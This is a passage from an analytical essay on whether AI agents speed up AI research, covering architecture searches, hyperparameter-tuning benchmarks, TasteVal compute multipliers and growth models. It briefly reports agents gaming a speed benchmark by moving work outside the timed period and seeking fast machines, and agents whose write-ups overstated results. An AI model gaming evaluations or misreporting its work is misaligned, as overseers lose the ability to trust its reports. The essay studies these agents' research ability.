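In the final comparison, the best new design averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, 0.97 percentage points more than DeltaNet. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The new design's lead came mostly from the eight tests used in the search, where it was 1.52 points ahead of DeltaNet. On the six new tests it was 0.25 points ahead. Differences this small may not be reliable, because Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, beat the original at both smaller model sizes but scored 0.58 points below it at this one. All the designs trained on the same number of tokens, but the five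 new ones processed them 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, so they had more computing time.

The search seems to have produced design rules that also work in other models. ASI-ARCH summarized what the 105 designs had in common as a set of rules and applied them to three other families of efficient models. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA had been the weakest of the three, and the rules brought it about level with the others.

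### A steady count and a flat curve

Xu and colleagues found that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. They conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries, which is probably true. However, random sampling would also produce a straight line, because its hit rate is constant. If the system's proposals had been getting better, the line should have curved upward.

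The slope of the line also depends on how many designs the researchers chose to verify. About 70% of the designs tested at 340 million parameters passed. If all 1,350 candidates had been tested and passed at that rate, the count would have been about 945 instead of 105. The untested candidates were probably weaker, so the count would be lower than 945, but it could still be several times 105.

ASI-ARCH cleared the first bar, beating DeltaNet, with 76% of its designs, so success was not rare for this system. It needed 1.3 trials per success, and the minimum possible is one. This is partly due to the language models, because random changes to a network's code would usually break it. But nobody measured how often a blind sampler would succeed, so we can't calculate a cost exponent from this run.

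The best score so far is more informative than the count. Xu and colleagues later ran shorter searches with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and for two of them reported the best score, out of a maximum of 3, at regular intervals. One search used the original notes on the literature, and the other used notes that GPT-5.5 had compiled.

| Designs tested | Best score, original notes | Best score, GPT-5.5's notes |
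|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 60 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 80 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 120 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

If trials were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected number of new records between the 20th and the 120th trial would be about ln(120/20), or 1.8. The table shows at least one in the first search and at least two in the second, so these curves look much like those of a searcher who learns nothing from earlier trials.

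They are short, though, and the scoring formula compresses large improvements. In the original run, the average loss and benchmark results of the top 50 designs kept improving after the combined score began to level off at around 900 experiments. But the top 50 of any sample tends to improve as the sample grows. About 78% of the state-of-the-art designs found after that point had parents from the first 900 experiments, so the later search mostly built on early finds.

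Noise in the small-scale tests may have made the search less effective. The design with the highest benchmark score at 340 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by 2.48 points at that size but by only 0.43 at 20 million. Of the 105 designs, the one with the largest lead at 20 million parameters led by 4.09 points there but by only 1.28 at 340 million. Each small-scale test used 500 questions, so an average over seven tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparisons between designs are somewhat more precise if all were tested on the same questions, but many of the small-scale leads were under one point.

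Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, giving each 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-ARCH's best training loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. ASI-ARCH had about 45 usable designs to choose from and OpenEvolve about 10, so some of that lead would have appeared even if their usable designs were equally good on average.

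### Genesys and later searches

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that looked for alternatives to the transformer. Genesys represents each design as a tree of components. A language model proposes replacing one component or combining parts of two designs, and a second model reviews the proposal. Other models then write the code one component at a time, while a checker tests each piece, for example to make sure that the network has no access to the words it is supposed to predict.

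The system produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. It trained many designs at the smallest size and fewer at each larger one, so this search also relies on small models as a proxy. The best designs beat known architectures, including GPT-2 and Mamba2, on six of nine common tests. A design exactly as good as a single rival would win at least six of the nine tests by luck about a quarter of the time, although beating several rivals at once is harder.

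As with ASI-ARCH, the number of designs trained reflects the budget and doesn't show that search was efficient. Cheng and colleagues provide more relevant evidence in their ablations, which remove parts of the system. New designs improved more steadily over time with the full system. Building the code piece by piece also raised the share of attempts that produced a valid design by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting. Direct prompting can therefore have succeeded no more than about 14% of the time, so the change cut the number of attempts per valid design at least sevenfold. This reduction would be the same for a mediocre design as for an excellent one, so it shortens the search by a constant factor, however rare the design.

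Proposals now take so little compute that a search can discard most of them. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes a search for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. In each round, the system requests more than 2,000 programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepts 1,080 and trains at most 16. The search trained 151 designs in about 3,171 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the calls to Gemini, which should count as part of the cost for the reasons Oved and colleagues give.

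In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), language models built image classifiers without a starting design or a hand-specified search space. Their designs had an average error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.55% that Li and Talwalkar reported for AmoebaNet. This is evidence that a language model can help narrow the search, which people used to do by hand. However, the two error rates come from different studies, and changes in training alone can move CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than the 0.5-point difference between them.

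### Returning to familiar designs

Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *LLM-NAS*, observed that GPT-4.1 favored familiar designs. They searched the networks in NAS-Bench-201 for the best accuracy at every speed, using a record of how fast each network runs on six devices. With an ordinary prompt, the model kept proposing similar networks from a small part of the search space. Asking for a range of speeds and showing the model earlier results helped, but still left gaps.

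As a remedy, they divided the space into six groups by the number of large convolutions, the operations that add most to a network's size, and made the model search each group separately. They measured success by hypervolume, which rises as a search finds better combinations of speed and accuracy and has a maximum close to 1 here.

| Version of the search | Average hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Language model and separate groups | 0.978 |
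| Separate groups, with ordinary evolution instead of the model | 0.843 |
| Language model without separate groups | 0.516 |

The language model improved a search that already forced variety, but without forced variety it did much worse than ordinary evolution that had it. Hypervolume heavily penalizes favoring familiar designs because the measure rewards coverage of every speed. Familiar designs did very well on accuracy alone. LLMatic, an earlier search based on a language model, reached 94.26% on CIFAR-10, and the best network that Zhu and colleagues found reached 94.37%.

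ASI-ARCH also stayed close to the literature. A language model classified the sources of the ideas in its designs, attributing 51.7% to published papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to neither was 6.6%, and most of these designs relied on familiar components such as gates and convolutions. So the more original ideas were less likely to succeed, at least in this search. This is a reason to propose designs with familiar components, but it doesn't show how many good unfamiliar designs the search missed.

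### Nine methods on the same task

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project gives a language model the training code of a small language model and lets it make any change that might improve the result. Each trial trains the small model, which has about 50 million parameters, for five minutes. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods on this task and tests some of them with several language models. Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of GPU training time and a starting score of about 0.991.

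Most of the methods could vary only 14 hyperparameters, within ranges the researchers had set. LLAMBO uses a language model within Bayesian optimization, and Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of it. In their own method, Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search and a language model chooses 30% of the trials.

| Method | Language model | Best score, with standard deviation across runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
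|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Editing the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Editing the code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Editing the code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
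| LLAMBO, original version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Choosing the 14 settings directly | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models don't beat the best classical methods by themselves. This is clear for the smaller models. Classical methods reached a similar score about four times faster than Qwen3.5-27B did when it edited the code. But Opus 4.6 finished only 0.0002 behind TPE, a classical method. That gap is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. The results also don't show that more capable models consistently search better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen.

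The smaller model had trouble using its own results. LLAMBO had access to every earlier failure, yet it ran out of memory about as often as random search. When Qwen chose the 14 settings directly, it almost never ran out of memory, but it made such small changes that it barely improved on the starting point. TPE's changes were about seven times as large.

Centaur had the best average score, but it's unclear how much the language model contributed. On its turns, the model receives the settings CMA-ES proposes and a summary of what CMA-ES has learned, and it almost always changes the proposal. In one run, the model chose 88 of the 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. Of its trials, 7% set a new best, compared with 10% of those CMA-ES chose alone. The model may have helped indirectly, by giving CMA-ES results for settings it wouldn't have tried.

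The hybrid did not clearly need a powerful model. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9744 when it chose 10% of the trials, close to the 0.9739 that Opus 4.6 scored when it chose 30%. Both Qwen versions did worse than CMA-ES alone when the language model chose 80% of the trials. These variations had only two runs each, and the study covers one small training task.

### Where an early lead comes from

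Language models might still have an advantage in the first few trials, when a classical method has little to learn from. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using Claude Haiku on eight tabular datasets with five runs on each. The searches covered four standard types of model and their settings. The table gives average accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-back parts of the training data.

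| Trials | Random search | TPE | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| 40 | 90.0% | 90.1% | Not run on all datasets |

Haiku appears to start far ahead because its first trial is a default configuration that the researchers supplied before calling the model. Haiku's own proposals added 0.40 points over the next 11 trials, but nothing on separate test data. When random search started from the same default, it was 0.20 points behind Haiku after two trials, about level after five and 0.37 points ahead after twelve. Other tests of language models should also compare them with random search from the same default, because a good default is part of what people already know about a problem.

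Stronger models did better when Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89.6% with the default and one proposal of its own, while random search with the default needed about twelve trials to match that. This advantage may come mainly from one dataset, on recognizing vehicles from their outlines. On that dataset, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82% on the test data, about the same as random search, while the other five models stayed within about two points of the default's 73.5%. All seven models scored about the same on the other seven datasets.

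*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer lead for newer models on 30 tasks from machine learning research. Each searcher saw the result of a starting configuration and then had five trials. On a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches a published result, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31. Random search scored −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

The scoring favours the language models, however, because it counts only the last trial. A random searcher who kept the best configuration seen, including the starting one, could never score below 0. TPE also normally begins with about ten random trials, so five may be too few for it to start using its results. The language models were also given the task descriptions and training logs. Scoring only the last trial seems fair for someone who has to commit to a fifth and final experiment, but it doesn't measure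 how many trials each method needs to find a good configuration.

In *LEAPBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 30 trials on each of 55 scientific optimization tasks and compared them with a form of Bayesian optimization. On 25 of the tasks, the model with the best final result was not the one that did best over the whole search. Comparing only final scores can therefore hide large differences in how many trials the models need.

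### Changing how a model learns

Tuning usually does not change the learning method. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Each agent had four hours on one GPU, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the result with an evaluation the agent could not use.

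A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best conceivable result. Across 290 attempts, using six models at various levels of reasoning effort, the average score was 0.166. Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent did worse than the original code or produced nothing usable. The scale makes these gains look small because its upper end is often unattainable. On one task, for example, a score of 1.0 would require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

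Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify what each of 263 submissions had changed. Of these, 141 altered only features such as the length of training, the hyperparameters or the number of trainable weights. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss or update rule, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. From the lowest reasoning effort to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may explain only part of the difference in scores.

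The largest gain came on a task that trains a language model to solve puzzles over several moves. With the original algorithm, which uses reinforcement learning, the model solves 17% of new puzzles. Some agents used a program to work out the best moves and trained the model to imitate them, and the model then solved 100%.

This task also allows a crude comparison of models at two levels of difficulty. Opus 5 beat the original algorithm in all five of its attempts, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, each did so in four of six. Opus 5 reached a solve rate of at least 99% in three of five attempts, Sol in two of six and Terra in one of six. Opus 5's success rate was therefore 1.5 times that of either GPT-5.6 version on the easier target, and 1.8 times Sol's and 3.6 times Terra's on the harder one. A lower exponent would produce this kind of growing advantage. But there were only 17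 attempts, and the models ran at different levels of effort. Opus 5's advantage on the easier target also couldn't have been larger, because it had already succeeded every time.

Some agents also reduced the compute needed for each trial. On a task to combine 72 trained image classifiers into one, an agent loaded the relevant weights of all 72 into GPU memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It could then compare five ways of combining the classifiers and optimize their proportions directly. The faster tests led to only modest gains, since the best submission from any agent on this task raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%.

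## Whether AI systems choose experiments better than human experts

An agent that edits its own training code can fail because it chose a poor experiment or because it wrote faulty code. *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, tries to measure only the choice of experiment. A "Researcher", either a language model or a person, describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, the "Coder", writes and runs the program and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it wasn't told whether the Researcher was a model or a person.

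### How the test works

The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, training small language models, modelling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, with about 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu. The goal is to lower a small model's average loss across the languages.

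Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models, within 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the chip is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think at length without using them up. The Researcher sees its scores on validation data, and its final result is a score on separate test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 each made six attempts per task.

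Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the compute multiplier by comparing two runs at the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model first reached that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. This comparison is not very informative for models far from the experts' level, so they compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converted the results. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of compute, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

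| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
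| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The comparison is also demanding for the models, because it sets their average attempt against the best of about three experts.

### Why the two trends differ

The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when it began doubling every three months. Final performance has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

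These two trends may reflect much the same improvement in different units. When returns diminish, a small gain in score corresponds to a large increase in compute. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold and the performance multiplier 1.6-fold, which is consistent with the score rising about 17% each time compute doubles. At that rate, a compute multiplier that doubles every 3 months would double performance about every 13 months.

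Diminishing returns may also explain part of the acceleration. Suppose an expert's score rises by 30% between the 5th and 10th hours but by only 5% between the 20th and 40th. A model would then have to improve its final score by 30% to double its multiplier from 1/8 to 1/4, but by only 5% to double it from 1/2 to 1. The multiplier would grow faster as models approached the expert's level, even if their scores improved steadily. Consistent with this, the recent doubling time was longer when Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier. But it stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for all budgets of 10 hours or more, so diminishing returns probably don't explain all of the acceleration.

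### Objections to the measure

The most serious objection is that the tasks come with a fast, reliable score, which much research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts still had the scoring method in the runs used for comparison, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

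The tasks are also small, and each Researcher runs one experiment at a time. Reaching a score in half the time on one chip doesn't mean a laboratory running thousands of experiments in parallel could get the same results with half as many chips.

Another possible problem is that people are worse than models at instructing a coding agent. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 proposals per run from the best experts, compared with 0.5 from Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts' descriptions were too vague. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, though, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing. Using a separate Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

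The experts had one clear advantage in handling noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This weakness would matter more in a search for very rare designs.

The compute multiplier also leaves out the cost of tokens and wages. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. About $100 of that was for 40 hours of GPU time, and most of the total went on tokens for the Researcher, the Coder and the agents that monitored them. An expert's run cost $9,123, nearly all of it wages. For experiments this small, saving on wages matters far more than saving on compute, but the reverse would be true in a search where each trial occupied thousands of chips for a week.

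More thinking can also substitute for some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, for 53% more total cost, though the interval around that estimate includes no improvement. Thinking could help by letting a Researcher predict results, since it doesn't need to run an experiment if it knows how it will turn out. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that noise allows.

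### Choosing among known ideas

A Researcher can do well on these tasks without inventing anything. In *TasteVal*, Fable 5.0 classified 540 final submissions from 18 models. It found that some followed an existing recipe, some combined published components and some altered a component, but none contained a component new to the literature. Fable also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

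The human submissions contained no inventions either, since 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined components and 8% altered a component. The result therefore shows that good combinations of known ideas do well when the search is limited to 40 hours on one chip, not that people are more inventive than models. The multiplier of 2.3 applies to that kind of search.

Evaluators tested whether Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could beat the speed record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using one A100, an older chip than the H100. Each model got five runs, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. Fable 5 reduced the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, an improvement of 7.6%. The other two could not improve on the record, so the evaluators started them from an earlier solution that took 2.59 seconds. Both models made it faster, mostly by shortening the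 training schedule.

Fable 5's main idea was to train on shrunken images at first and switch to full size later. Researchers had long used this on ImageNet, but the published CIFAR-10 records did not use it. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 mistakenly concluded that a known solution already included it. A design that one model rarely tries can therefore be common in another's trials, even when both models consider the idea.

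Fable's measured improvement was 22%, but some of that came from moving work outside the timed period or looking for unusually fast machines. After the evaluators removed such changes and ran the best solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%. Jaffe and Sherburn also audited every run in TasteVal and found no rule-breaking in the final submissions from the leading models.

People working with a model may gain less than the model's own multiplier suggests. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. TasteVal's compute multiplier is about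 4.3 times as high for the slightly newer Fable 5.1 as for Opus 4.6, but it measures GPU time rather than people's time, so the two figures needn't agree. The pilot doesn't show how working with either model compares with working without AI.

### Tests of invention

Models have done much worse when the aim was to match original human research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments cost thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but still did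 not fully solve the task.

This is good evidence that those agents could not reliably reach that threshold within the budget, but weaker evidence that a human would have done better. Owen and Bye compare the agents with a method that worked well enough to publish, and nobody has counted the human projects with similar aims that failed. The cost per hit for humans should include the cost of those failures.

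Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert review instead of a single numerical score. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when tabular data has changed. An agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus GPU time, to write a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

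The agents did all the engineering, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of the model credits unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, although R&D World reports that this agent used the full $3,000 in just over two days.

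The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two projects. But Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final scores on *TasteVal*, so a model can be good at choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem and still be poor at deciding what would answer an open question. A search for a new kind of model design probably needs both abilities.

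Proposals for new research show a similar pattern. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers published in 2026. It scored the overlap in problem, motivation, approach and research plan, giving rare matches more weight. On this measure, human papers from 2026 covered 11% to 14% of one another's ideas, and the models' proposals covered about 18% as much. The proposals matched the problems people worked on much more often than the specific approaches they took.

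In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper. This is evidence that the low match didn't come from the models finding good ideas that people missed. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap with the human papers, which suggests that some human ideas are extremely rare among these models' proposals.

Matching human ideas may not be a good measure of research ability, though. Under every prompting method, Llama 4 Scout, an old and fairly weak model, matched more human ideas in machine learning systems than the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, perhaps because general proposals are easier to match. At least four of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

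People also find it difficult to judge proposals without running them. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

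### What a multiplier buys

Suppose each better design is ten times rarer than the last. If the exponent is a, each step takes 10ᵃ times as much experimental compute as the one before. A searcher with multiplier M can therefore cover

log M / (a × log 10)

steps with the compute that would previously have covered none. With an exponent of 1 and a multiplier of 2.3, this is 0.36, or about a third of one step. A multiplier that doubles every 3 months grows tenfold in about 10 months, which is enough for one full step.

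| Exponent | Extra compute per step | Steps covered by a multiplier of 2.3 | Months per step if the multiplier doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.36 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.72 | 5.0 |
| 0.33 | 2.1 times | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Uncertainty in the measurements greatly affects these estimates. With an exponent of 1, the interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier corresponds to 0.06 to 0.64 of a step, and the interval for the doubling time corresponds to one step every 6 to 17 months. At the rate before December 2025, a step would take almost four years.

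An improving constant can therefore have a large effect even if the exponent never changes. But a design a million times rarer is six tenfold steps away, and at an exponent of 1, the constant would have to keep doubling for five years before the same compute could reach it. At an exponent of 0.33, this would take less than two years. The value of each step also depends on how much better the rarer designs are. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 8.2-fold, almost a full step at an exponent of 1, while the final score rose 1.6-fold.

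### Data that would show a change of exponent

Suppose a newer model needs half as much compute as an older one to find a one-in-a-hundred design. Testing both on rarer designs would give one of two patterns.

| Random draws per hit | Newer model's multiplier if only the constant improved | Newer model's multiplier if the exponent also fell from 1 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6.3 |
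| 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 |

*TasteVal* includes a limited version of this test. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. If the compute it needs grows as the experts' compute to the power r, its multiplier grows as the budget to the power 1 − r. A change of at most 1.2-fold over a fourfold range of budgets puts r between about 0.87 and 1.13. This is consistent with a better constant and an unchanged exponent, but the range is narrow and the uncertainty in each multiplier is much larger than the change. The result is also relative to experts, whose own exponent nobody has measured.

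A better experiment would use a wider range of thresholds, ideally in a space where random sampling can establish the hit rates. Both models should attempt the same tasks many times, because differences between tasks cause most of the uncertainty in TasteVal. The experiment should also count runs that never reach a threshold, since leaving them out would make the rarest designs look easier to find than they are.

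Where random sampling would never succeed, the cost to human researchers could serve as the baseline. METR (2026) proposed plotting performance against total cost for people and for agents, and finding the budget at which people become the better value. It illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents in METR's earlier tests did well on small budgets and fell behind on larger ones. If so, the agents' costs started lower than people's but rose faster (a better constant but a worse exponent). However, on four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted costs, Opus 5.5 was ahead of the experts at every budget they observed.

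Speedruns also provide a ready-made series of thresholds. Prime Intellect gave agents a version scored by the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a fixed loss. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim was 2,600. Recording how much compute successive AI models use to reach 3,200 steps, then 3,000, then 2,800 would show whether newer models' advantage grows as the target gets harder. The models would need to have had no exposure to the record solutions, because a model that can reproduce one can reach the hardest threshold on its first trial.

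## Whether better designs become harder to find as the field advances

A single search has a fixed target, but the standard for a whole field rises with each published improvement because the next design has to beat it. If improvements get rarer as designs get better, the field needs more and more research to keep advancing at the same rate. Economists have measured this effect in other technologies, but forecasters disagree about how strong it is in AI.

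### More researchers for the same progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves roughly every 13 years.

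Falling productivity doesn't have to slow progress if the supply of research grows fast enough. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while the research needed grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. If chips had been able to design their successors, and twice the density had meant twice the research, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the need for it. AI systems, unlike chips, are increasingly able to design their successors.

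### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows the same process on a small scale, because anyone can build on the current record. Every entry must reach the same loss on eight H100 chips. The table uses the list of records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), extended to March 2026.

| Period | Record time in minutes | New records | Average cut per record | Days to halve the time at that pace |
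|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.03 | 11 | 18% | 55 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 | 9 | 6% | 87 |
| January to October 2025 | 3.01 to 2.35 | 20 | 1.2% | 750 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 36 | 1.4% | About 200 |

The third row starts slightly above the end of the second because the organizers changed the timing rules and updated the software.

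In the NanoGPT speedrun, the average gain per record fell about 15-fold and then stopped falling. After October 2025, records also came much more often, about one every four days. A plateau may not mean that ideas have run out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, by which time contestants had already applied many optimizations. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive SI, which uses AI to do AI research, had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

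Measuring research productivity requires measuring effort, which is harder to count than records. Interviews with two prolific contributors, together with a language model's reading of the submitted code, suggest that each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work since January 2025. This hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Before 2025, a 1% improvement took an hour or two, but most of those records applied techniques others had already published. The count leaves out the hours spent inventing those techniques, so at least part of the apparent drop in productivity is not real.

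### When research speeds itself up

Most of the debate about AI uses a simple growth model. S is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing can achieve, and R is the amount of research:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling progress takes twice as much research if λ is 1, but four times as much if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the progress that the same research produces.

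Rising rarity is one reason for β to be above zero. Suppose that each time S doubles, designs that improve on it by another 1% become four times rarer. Random search then needs four times as many trials for the same improvement, so β is 2. More generally, if the hit rate falls as S^(−k) and the search has a cost exponent of a, then

β = a × k

as long as λ is 1 and the cost per trial stays the same. With k at 2, a search with an exponent of 0.33 has a β of about 0.67.

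Now suppose that AI does the research, so that R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ / β

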